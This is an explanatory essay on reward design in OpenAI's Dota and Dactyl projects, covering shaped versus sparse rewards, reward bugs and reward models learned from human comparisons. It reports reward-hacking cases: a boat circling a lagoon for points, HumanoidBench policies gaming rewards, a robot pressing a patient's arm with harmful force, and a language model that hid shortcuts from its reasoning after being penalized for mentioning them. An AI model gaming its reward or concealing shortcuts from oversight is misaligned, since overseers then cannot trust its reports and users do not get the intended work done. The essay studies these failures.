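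The tuning also had to change with the hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy on their modified robot, its median fell from 13 to 2. A new policy trained with the old ranges reached a median of only 1. In simulation, both policies still had a median of 50.

The team developed automatic domain randomization to replace choosing the ranges by hand. Training starts with a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot. In some episodes, the program sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the upper or lower end of its current range. After 240 such episodes for the same end of the range, it averages the number of goals the policy reached. It widens the range slightly if the average is at least 20 and narrows it if the average is 10 or less, so the task becomes harder as the policy improves. The program uses only the number of goals reached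 to make these adjustments, not the shaped reward.

A policy trained this way reached a median of 11.5 on the block task, compared with 1 for the policy that used the old ranges with the same training time and computing power. A version trained longer and on a larger scale reached 42, more than three times the best 2018 result with a movable wrist.

People still had to decide which properties the program should vary, set its thresholds and improve the simulated hand. For example, they modeled the fingers' coupled joints with additional tendons and pulleys and recalibrated their movement. In tests with a simplified Rubik's cube, a policy trained in the old simulation averaged 4.8 face rotations on the robot, while one trained in the improved simulation averaged 14.3.

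## Training with only wins or goals rewarded

OpenAI removed the shaped reward in both forms of Dota and trained on success alone to measure what the shaped reward contributed. Both programs became competent players but needed far more training than programs with a shaped reward. OpenAI published no such test for Dactyl. The closest evidence comes from simulated tasks with the same model of robot hand. In those tasks, rewarding only success worked better than rewarding the program for getting closer to the target, as long as it could also learn from its failed attempts.

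### One against one

In June 2018, OpenAI described a version of the one-against-one bot that received a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway, whereas shaped runs usually improved smoothly. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, compared with 90 for the best one-against-one bot. (These ratings are on a different scale from OpenAI Five's.)

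OpenAI called 70 the level of semi-professional players. The semi-professional who tested the bot had a matchmaking rating of 7,500, higher than 99.99 percent of players. According to OpenAI's timeline, the bot trained with shaped rewards barely won its first game against this tester on July 8, 2017. A month later it beat professionals rated 8,500 and 8,900.

When OpenAI first presented the bot, Irpan wrote that training it on wins alone "barely kisses the realm of possibility". The experiment turned out to need only 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors (GPUs), while OpenAI Five was training on 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs at the time.

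The factor of ten is rough, since OpenAI gave it only as an order of magnitude. It also doesn't apply to the highest level, because the win/loss version never reached that level.

### Five against five

Berner and colleagues later ran a small experiment with the full team game, switching off every reward except the one for the result. This made team spirit irrelevant, since winning is a Team reward.

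The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155. A hand-written bot that can beat beginners but not amateurs is rated about 100, so the agent would win practically every game against it. The researchers were surprised that it learned to play this well, but they reported that it needed much more experience than an agent trained with the shaped reward.

In OpenAI's tests of batch size, shaped runs with the same baseline settings reached a skill rating of at least 175 in about a week. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning more than 95 percent of games. Four identical shaped runs differed by only about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the shaped and win/loss runs. However, OpenAI reported only one win/loss run, and such runs may vary more than shaped ones.

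The win/loss agent played the start of the game less effectively than the end, where it had learned to coordinate fights. The way OpenAI collected its data may explain this. A 45-minute game reached the training system in about 80 pieces of 34 seconds each, and only the last one contained the result. For the others, the network had to learn from its own prediction of the return at the end of the piece. Information about what wins games therefore spread backward from the end of the game as these predictions gradually improved, and reached the opening last.

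Final results were also rare. A batch in these small experiments contained about 123,000 time steps, as many as in six full games, so each update included about six final results on average. A shaped reward would have provided feedback on gold, experience and health throughout the batch.

### The change of horizon

The two Dota agents in this comparison differed in horizon as well as reward. The shaped agent's horizon was 180 seconds, while the win/loss agent's was one hour so that a distant win would still count.

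The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of removing the shaped terms and lengthening the horizon. Part of the penalty may come from the long horizon, which can slow early training. A shaped run with a one-hour horizon would help separate the two effects, but Berner and colleagues do not report one. The combined effect is still the relevant one for a designer deciding whether to write a shaped reward, because rewarding only wins in such a long game also requires a long horizon.

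The experiment also removed all the shaped terms at once. Apart from testing the lane assignments, which helped little, OpenAI did not measure what individual entries in the table contributed. A much shorter list, perhaps with only gold, experience and buildings, might have worked about as well.

### An estimate of the savings

Training Rerun, the second full agent, took about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) If the factor of ten from the one-against-one game also applied here, training Rerun on wins alone would have taken about 1,500 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice the 770 used in OpenAI Five's entire ten-month run.

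The true factor could be higher, because a team game makes it harder to work out which hero's actions led to a win. It could be lower, because Rerun's batches were eight times as large as those in the small experiments and contained about 50 results each. The estimate also assumes that a win/loss agent would eventually reach the same level, which neither experiment showed.

Berner and colleagues found that an agent could learn without the additional rewards, but they also write that these rewards were "important for successful training". The two claims are compatible because the project's aim was to beat professionals. The version that beat the world champions was rated 254, about 100 points above the win/loss agent. The two experiments are good evidence that wins alone can teach competent play and that shaping saved a great deal of computing, but they don't show whether shaping was necessary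 for superhuman play.

*Action Guidance* (2020) describes a method that uses a shaped reward to speed up learning but eventually trains the main agent on the sparse reward. The method worked on the full game of μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, with the match result as the main agent's only reward. The paper left stronger opponents to future work.

### Other games without shaping

Training on results alone has failed in some games that are much shorter than Dota. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark of one-on-one fighting games, found that standard algorithms did not learn to play well from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The benchmark therefore added rewards for damaging the opponent and penalties for taking damage.

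In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with PPO on wins and losses alone. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture each other's base. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

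In a normal game the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent hardly ever captures the enemy's by chance. Straka and colleagues began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance each time the agent won at least 60 percent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. Like shaping, this gives the agent its first informative reward sooner, but it leaves the reward itself unchanged.

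An earlier Generals.io agent by two of the same researchers used potential-based shaping and recordings of expert games, and it reached only the top 25. The new agent also had a different network and a much faster simulator, so the earlier agent's lower rank doesn't show that shaping held it back. The new simulator can run more than 40 million turns per second on a single GPU, thousands of times as many as the old one ran on a CPU. When games run this fast, a reward that needs many of them is much less of a problem. OpenAI had no comparable simulator for Dota and ran its training games at about half the normal speed, on tens of thousands of CPU cores.

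### Learning from missed goals

A robot that has to reach many different goals can learn more from a failed attempt than a Dota team can from a lost game. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot earns no reward, but it would have been a goal if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

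Hindsight experience replay makes use of this information in four steps:

1. The policy receives a goal as part of its input and tries to reach it.
2. The program stores every step of the attempt together with the goal and the reward, which is 0 if the goal has been reached and −1 otherwise.
3. It stores the same steps again with a different goal, one that the attempt actually reached, and recalculates the rewards.
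4. The networks train on both versions.

Replacing the goal is valid because the goal affects only which actions the policy chooses, not how the puck responds to them. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. PPO is on-policy, so OpenAI could not simply have added the method to Dactyl's training. Plappert and colleagues listed combining the method with PPO as an open research problem.

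A simple puzzle shows how much hindsight experience replay can help. A program flips one switch at a time until a row of switches matches a target pattern, receiving a reward of −1 at every step until then. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so random flipping will practically never produce the right one. An ordinary deep Q-network solved the puzzle with at most 13 switches, but with hindsight experience replay it easily solved rows of up to 50.

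Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and moving it. DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, solved none of the tasks by itself but solved all three almost perfectly with hindsight experience replay. The best substitute goals were positions the object reached later in the same attempt.

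### When the distance reward failed

The same 2017 experiments also tried replacing the sparse reward with shaped ones of the form

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ,

where g is the target position and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action. With λ = 1 and p = 1, this is the distance that the object has moved toward the target, the same idea as Dactyl's reward for reducing the angle. None of the shaped rewards solved any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight experience replay. Adding a term that drew the gripper toward the object did not help either.

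Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. The shaped reward differed greatly from the actual criterion for success, which was whether the object ended up close enough to the target. It also penalized moving the object the wrong way, which discouraged exploration. Some agents that could not yet control the object precisely learned not to touch it.

Dactyl succeeded with a similar progress term a year later, but in conditions that made shaping easier. The block started on the palm, so almost any finger movement could change the block's angle, whereas the arm first had to reach its object. Dactyl also received a separate bonus for success and trained on far more experience. No published experiment shows which of these differences mattered most.

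### Sparse rewards for a simulated hand

Plappert and colleagues applied hindsight experience replay to a simulated Shadow hand, the same model that Dactyl used. The hand had to turn a block, an egg-shaped object or a pen to a target orientation, and in some versions also move it to a target position. It received 0 whenever the object was within the tolerance and −1 otherwise. The task resembled Dactyl's, but the experiments were much smaller:

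| | Plappert and colleagues | Dactyl |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 at the target, −1 elsewhere | Reduction in angle, 5 for a target, −20 for a drop |
| Tolerance for the angle | 0.1 radians | 0.4 radians |
| Algorithm | DDPG, with and without hindsight experience replay | PPO |
| Processor cores | 19 | 6,144 |
| Simulated experience | About 18 days | About 3 years with fixed physical properties, 100 years with variation |
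| Test | One target per attempt | Up to 50 targets in a row |

The 0.1-radian tolerance made success very rare for an untrained hand. Only about one in 19,000 block orientations is that close to a given target, compared with one in 300 for Dactyl's tolerance.

The researchers compared sparse rewards with dense ones based on the distance to the goal, each with and without hindsight experience replay, and repeated every experiment five times. Without hindsight experience replay, DDPG often failed to learn the hand tasks at all. With it, the hand learned every task at least partly, and the sparse reward worked significantly better than the dense one. The pen was the hardest object because it easily slips off the hand or gets stuck between the fingers, and no training setup fully solved it.

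In tests with the robot arm, the better reward depended on the algorithm. Ordinary DDPG usually learned more easily from dense rewards, while DDPG with hindsight experience replay did best with sparse ones. Plappert and colleagues give two reasons why sparse rewards can work better. A dense reward may favor a poor strategy, and it requires the network that predicts the return to learn a complicated function of positions and rotations, whereas with a sparse reward the network only has to distinguish success from failure.

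These results don't show how Dactyl would have done with a sparse reward, because Dactyl used a different algorithm and had to work on a real robot.

A rough calculation suggests that a bonus for reaching targets might have been enough to get training started. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained Dactyl on about two years of simulated experience per hour, enough for roughly 8 million attempts of 8 seconds each. If targets are spread evenly over all orientations, about one in 130 needs a turn of less than 0.2 radians (11 degrees) to come within the tolerance. That makes about 60,000 easy targets per hour, and a hand moving at random would probably reach some of them. But if the penalty of 20 for drops remained, the hand might have learned to hold the block still before it learned to turn it.

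## Bugs, side effects and upkeep of the rewards

OpenAI occasionally had to fix its Dota reward. One fix corrected a programming error, and others were meant to break habits the agents had developed. Two of the fixes later looked unnecessary. The most informative case arose by accident when a change to the network made the agent win more often while its reward stayed about the same.

### A penalty for reaching level 25

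Heroes gain levels by earning experience, and in 2018 the highest level was 25. The ordinary reward for experience encouraged heroes to climb toward that level, but OpenAI disclosed in June of that year that a bug in its code had given a large negative reward for reaching it.

Agents trained with this code still beat good players. They won all their games against teams of OpenAI employees, audience members and employees of Valve, Dota's publisher. They also won two of their first three games against each of two other teams, an amateur team in the 93rd percentile of players and a semi-professional team in the 99th. OpenAI compared this training run with one where it had fixed several bugs at once, including rare crashes, so the effect of the level-25 penalty alone is unknown.

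The penalty probably mattered little in the matches, because they ended too early for heroes to reach level 25. In luafun's experience table, a hero needs about 16,000 points in total to reach level 10 and to go from level 20 to 25. At 500 points a minute, that would take 32 minutes, not counting the ten levels in between. The four games that Berner and colleagues list for June 6, 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. Training games could run longer, so the bug may still have slowed learning.

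### Heroes in one lane

All five heroes stayed together in a single lane, but no coding error caused this. A hero that left the group would probably have died more often and weakened its teammates, so small changes to the policy did not increase the reward, even though spreading out would have been better for the team.

OpenAI responded by penalizing heroes for leaving their assigned lanes. At the start of each training game, the program randomly assigned every hero to some of the lanes and chose a random time at which the penalty would end. In the final table the penalty is 0.15 points per second, equal to the reward for 25 gold. Before sharing and scaling, a hero that spent 33 seconds outside its assigned lanes lost about as much as it would earn by winning the game. The network received the assignment as an input, so it could learn to follow it. Because the assignments were random, the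 penalty made the heroes try many ways of dividing up the map rather than teaching them a particular one.

Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary in the end. The assignments may still have helped when OpenAI introduced them, since the network and much of the training setup had changed by the time of the test. The lane penalty stayed in the reward table, and only an experiment could show that it had little effect by then.

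### Roshan and creep blocking

Killing the monster Roshan brings the Aegis, which earns each hero 5 points, but early agents were far too weak to do so and learned never to go near it. By the time they were strong enough, they no longer tried, so they never found out that they could now win. A larger reward for the Aegis would not have helped, because agents cannot learn from a reward they never receive.

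OpenAI changed the game instead of the reward, setting Roshan's health at random between zero and the full value in each training game. The agents sometimes met a Roshan that was almost dead, killed it, and discovered the reward. As a side effect, according to Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, the agents spent too much time checking Roshan's health and tried to kill it whenever they saw a chance.

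Checking Roshan's health was sensible in training, where it might be low, but pointless at the start of a match against people, where it is always full. Berner and colleagues list the randomized health among the final network's inputs, which should have made scouting trips less useful. They don't report whether the habit disappeared.

In 2017, OpenAI trained a separate model with the creep-blocking reward, and the one-against-one bot used it only for the opening of the match. During the week of the bot's public matches, OpenAI updated this model, which raised the bot's TrueSkill by one point. Further training before the next match added two more. The team used an older bot for the first wave of one match because the newer version was still baiting its opponents there. More self-play soon fixed the problem without any change to the reward, because the bot learned to counter the baiting.

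The two-against-two model learned creep blocking by itself, probably because the ordinary reward already encouraged it, since gold and experience are safer to collect near a player's own tower. This model had trained for longer than planned, and OpenAI does not report giving the one-against-one bot the same extra time. The special reward may therefore have saved time in 2017, even if the bot could eventually have learned to block without it.

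### The 128 leftover parameters

While debugging a failed surgery, a member of the Dota team found that setting 128 of the network's 159 million parameters to zero made it stronger. The modified network won about 55 percent of its games against the original.

The parameters were left over from the short-lived attempt to choose team spirit at random for each game. The network needed the current value as an input, so each of the four possible values had its own list of 128 learned numbers, which the network received along with its observations. When OpenAI ended the experiment, it could not easily remove the lists with its surgery tools, so it fed the network the same list in every game.

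A list that never changes carries no information. If g stands for the real observations and E for the 128 constant numbers, the next layer of the network computes

W₁g + W₂E + B,

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights and B is a learned constant. Since W₂E is constant too, training could have produced the same effect by adjusting B. The engineers therefore saw no harm in leaving the numbers in place. They also had no reason to expect that zero would be a good value, and they still could not explain it afterwards. When they moved the 128 numbers in other, random directions, the agent always got worse.

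By chance, a person found an improvement that ten months of very large-scale training had not produced. Berner and colleagues believe training did not produce it because the shaped reward was about the same before and after the change. PPO optimizes expected return, so it does not push the agent toward a change that leaves that return the same, even if the agent would win more games.

The weights in the reward table show how easily this can happen. After subtracting the enemy's rewards, a win is worth 5 points to each hero and a loss −5. Raising the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent therefore adds

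0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 points

before discounting. Falling behind by 5 gold per minute over a 40-minute game costs a hero about the same amount. An agent that gave up this trivial amount of gold to win one more game in twenty would see no change in its reward. Berner and colleagues do not say which rewards had fallen to offset the extra wins, so the gold is only an illustration.

A 55 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 TrueSkill points, less than the 2 points that typically separate identical small training runs. The improvement was therefore too small to matter much for the project, and noise in the training signal could also explain why PPO missed it. OpenAI could have tested this explanation by raising the weight on winning and checking whether training moved the 128 numbers toward zero, but it reported no such test.

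Even so, this is the clearest published sign that the reward and the goal had diverged. Only the win rate changed here, whereas in the Divine Rapier episode reward and TrueSkill fell together, so the falling reward at least showed that something had gone wrong.

### Do small errors always grow?

People often worry that training magnifies small mistakes in hand-written goals, because a powerful learner will find and exploit whatever the reward wrongly favors. Jaime Sevilla took the level-25 bug as evidence against this view, since OpenAI Five played well despite a seriously faulty reward. Sevilla called the evidence far from conclusive and suggested distorting a reward on purpose to see how much distortion it takes before behavior breaks down. People who replied suggested that the error might have been softened because the agents had many other shaped rewards to learn from and played as a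 team whose members' rewards might be linked.

The harm an error does also depends on how often the agent encounters it and what the agent can gain from it. The level-25 bug mistakenly penalized the agent only at the end of long games, so it affected few decisions, and the worst response was to avoid the last level. A mistaken bonus of the same size for something repeatable, like the bonus that sent the simulated bicycle in circles, could have ruined the agent. The level-25 bug shows that not every error grows, but it is little evidence about errors the agent can exploit.

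A misplaced penalty can also do harm if the agent can easily get around it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

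The closest thing to Sevilla's proposed experiment is in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). It used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

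A reward function for this task needs just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 sets of numbers with a standard algorithm, Q-learning, and changed only the discount factor. Some rewards that worked well with one discount factor failed with another. The scores below are averages over 1,000 training runs of 400,000 steps each:

| Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Steps without hunger, γ = 0.99 | Steps without hunger, lower γ |
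|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 12,600 | 94,300 (γ = 0.8) |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5,200 | 93,500 (γ = 0.5) |
| −0.05 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 99,100 | 9,900 (γ = 0.5) |

The table shows extreme cases, but the pattern was general. Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards at γ = 0.99 and again at γ = 0.8. The two rankings scored 0.07 on a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In a test of 107 rewards, the rankings for PPO and a deep Q-network were unrelated, although those for PPO and A2C, a similar algorithm, agreed somewhat.

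By this standard, OpenAI's table was robust. It kept working while the horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds and team spirit rose to 1, and Rerun used it to learn from scratch. But the team chose those settings with the table already in place and reversed some changes that didn't work. The team had also considered Q-learning and other methods early in the project but kept PPO because it was the first to make progress, so nobody knows how well the same 21 entries would have worked with a different algorithm.

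### The labor of writing rewards

By Berner and colleagues' account, the Dota reward needed little upkeep. After the first version, they made only "minor tweaks" when new versions of the game came out. The number of tweaks is unknown. Their list of surgeries has changes on 15 dates, mostly new items, observations and game versions, but it leaves out minor changes such as improved reward weights. A deny earns 0.2 in the earlier weights that Kollortz reproduced and 0.15 in the final table, so at least one weight probably changed. The choice of what to reward seems to have been more stable than the exact weights.

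OpenAI Five's first reward may not have been close to the best, even though it was revised only a few times. A single small training run took about a week on 128 GPUs and 6,400 processor cores, and the team says it lacked the resources to investigate every detail. Weights that worked tolerably were likely to stay. Dactyl's designers also kept their reward unchanged, but they spent months tuning the simulator and locked a wrist joint when the hand kept dropping the block.

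Most people who write rewards seem to revise them more. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners at companies and universities about the last reward function each had designed. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching the trained agent. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too soon, and seven to close a loophole the agent was exploiting.

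*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports a similar ratio for rewards written by Eureka, a system that uses a language model to write reward code. Across 20 tasks with robot hands, 21.2 percent of the rewards gave no useful learning signal, and 10.4 percent let the agent earn a high reward while failing the task. The two sources measure different things, but both suggest that a faulty reward is more likely to provide too little guidance than to let the agent cheat. OpenAI's trouble with lanes and Roshan was mostly of the first kind, since the agents were stuck in a mediocre habit and had not found a way to cheat.

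Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly students, design a reward for Hungry Thirsty in an hour. Each tried about four rewards. Only 47 percent submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task for every placement of food and water. Almost all participants added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the goal alone. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm.

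The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation looked without working out what an agent would do to collect the most reward over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards turned out to be staying at the water and drinking repeatedly, which earns 0.3 at every step. Leaving is risky because the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39 percent chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again.

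OpenAI's table mostly avoids this problem because it rewards changes. A hero earns points for gaining health or gold, not for having them, so it can't build up reward by standing still. Dactyl's progress term works the same way. The main exception in the Dota table is the lane penalty, which grows with every second a hero spends in the wrong place.

The goal itself is harder to state for self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning. Thirteen clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the center of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. The penalty for changing lanes resembles OpenAI's lane penalty and has an obvious drawback, since a car may need to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.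 Eight of the papers described how their reward was designed, and all eight used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true goal and the shaping terms separately, reporting results for both, and using trial and error only on the shaping, to help the agent learn. Otherwise, a designer who keeps editing the reward until the agent looks good may change the goal without noticing. OpenAI could always judge its agents by the number of games won. A driving program has no such score, because its designers must weigh safety, travel time, comfort, the law and the interests of people outside the car.

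Rewards that many researchers have used for years can still contain loopholes, and so can newer ones in public benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the hand-written rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, but the study's human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both were co-authors. Two simple scripts earned about as much reward by hopping while facing backward or rocking in place. In another benchmark, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The script results and the force measurement don't depend on the raters' judgment.

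Better feedback makes setting reward weights easier, but still not quick. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 saw pairs of recorded landings, along with which landing an expert preferred and the total reward their current weights gave each one. Six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices overall.

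Agents trained on the final weights landed on the target in 63 percent of attempts for the group with the score, compared with 20 percent for the group without it. Participants with the score also reported a 30 percent lower mental workload. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few participants. Both groups put in considerable effort, changing the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

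These participants could make so many changes because they got feedback immediately, without having to train an agent each time. At a week per training run, testing 50 versions of the Dota reward one after another would have taken almost a year.

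## Rewards learned from human comparisons

During the same period, other researchers at OpenAI were looking for an alternative to hand-written rewards like those used for Dota and the robot hand. In June 2017, two months before the one-against-one Dota bot first beat professionals, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people only compare short video clips. A neural network learns a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions.

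### The boat race

Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had described an agent that learned the wrong behavior in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress toward the finish. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go together with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

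DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. The fault is the same as in the bicycle example, but the game's designers, rather than OpenAI's researchers, wrote this reward for players who already wanted to finish the race.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including imitating human players, reusing a reward learned from many similar games, and having people judge the agent's behavior. It guessed that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.

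### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked out the last of these ideas in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its rewards come from a second network, the reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behavior. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
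3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, learning to predict which clip people prefer.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. In the simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on the true scores of the clips.

The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. If the numbers for clip A add up to R(A) and those for clip B to R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

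P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings and TrueSkill, which the Dota project used, similarly convert the gap between two scores into a probability of winning.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to do a backflip. In clip A it leans back and starts to rotate, and the reward model's numbers add up to 1.2. In clip B it hops on the spot, for a total of 0.4. The formula gives

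P(A) = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) ≈ 0.69.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.37 if the person picks A and 1.17 if the person picks B. If the person picks B because the robot in A was about to land on its head, the loss pushes A's total down and B's total up, each with a strength of 0.69, the probability the model had given to A. With a step size of 0.5, A's total falls to 0.855, B's rises to 0.745, and P(A) drops to 0.53. If the person had picked A, the push would have had a strength of only 0.31, because the model had already given A the higher probability.

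Training adjusts the network's weights rather than the clips' reward totals directly, so one comparison also changes the rewards for similar clips. A few hundred comparisons can therefore produce a reward for behavior that nobody has watched.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change the predictions, because the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and spread. If the agent could control when an episode ended, a bonus at every step could do harm by favoring long episodes. The researchers had removed such endings for a different reason, which was that stopping an episode whenever a robot falls over reveals part of the task. Dactyl's designers, however, ended the episode when the hand dropped the object.

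To handle uncertainty, the system trains several reward models, usually three, averages their outputs, and asks people about the clips on which the models disagree most. In some tasks, choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random. The system also assumes that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which would lower the 69 percent in the example to 67 percent.

### Tasks and results

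Most of the test tasks already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the results. They could also replace the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. These synthetic labels show how well the method works when the judge makes no mistakes.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
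| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning in most games, better than the true reward in Enduro, stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The two-legged robot moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the episode |

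Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. In the Atari games, the clips they saw made up at most about half a percent of the agent's 50 million steps.

Atari was the harder test. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. It never came close in Breakout, where it scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels. Human labels often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suspect that the short clips of Q*bert were confusing to judge.

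The last three tasks in the table had no reward function, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. For the backflip, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the learned reward with one that the team wrote by hand:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Here joint effort measures how hard the joints push in the direction they are already moving. Writing this formula took two hours, while the comparisons took less than one. Both robots learned to backflip, so the short formula was enough, but the team found the robot trained with it a lot less elegant. This is only weak evidence of how much labor comparisons save, because it covers a single behavior judged by the people who invented the method.

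### When the learned reward beat the true one

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the simulated robots did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. The labels contained no information beyond the true reward, so human insight cannot explain the gain. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the reward model gives positive rewards to any behavior that usually leads to high reward. An ideal potential also rewards a good move immediately, before its consequences occur.

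In two other cases, human judges shaped the reward. Contractors judging Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones. The benchmark's reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, an untrained agent hardly ever passes another car by chance. Contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing, and an agent trained on their labels beat one trained by the same algorithm on the game's score.

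Rewarding progress toward passing a car is much like rewarding a Dota hero for gold. The method therefore leaves shaping to the judgment of the people who compare the clips, and that judgment can be wrong. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which applied the method to nine games and also let the agent learn from recordings of an expert player. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The labelers had favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a useless movement. In Montezuma's Revenge, labelers also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying.

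### The published case for learned rewards

OpenAI argued in 2016 that it is often difficult or impossible to write down exactly what an agent should do, so designers use imperfect measures that are easy to compute. The 2017 post called removing the need "for humans to write goal functions" a step toward safe AI, because even a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behavior.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out the fullest version of the case in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018). They point out that most useful work, such as answering emails or running a business, has no built-in reward function, and that the goal exists only in the user's intentions. They propose training a reward model to learn what the user wants and using reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. The user then only has to judge outcomes, and the learning algorithm works out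 which actions led to them. If the agent misbehaves, researchers can check the reward model and the policy separately.

The proposal assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough from a realistic amount of feedback, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues find the first assumption plausible because networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, and is doubtful for a long novel or a complex computer network. For such cases they suggest training assistants to help the user judge, for example by summarizing the novel's plot, and then using those assistants to train a more capable agent. They did not know whether errors would grow from one generation of agents to the next.

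### Whether Dota or Dactyl prompted the argument

The 2016 and 2017 posts came too early to draw on OpenAI Five or Dactyl. Leike and colleagues wrote after OpenAI had presented both, but they cite Dota 2 only as a game where progress is easy to measure because there is a clear winner.

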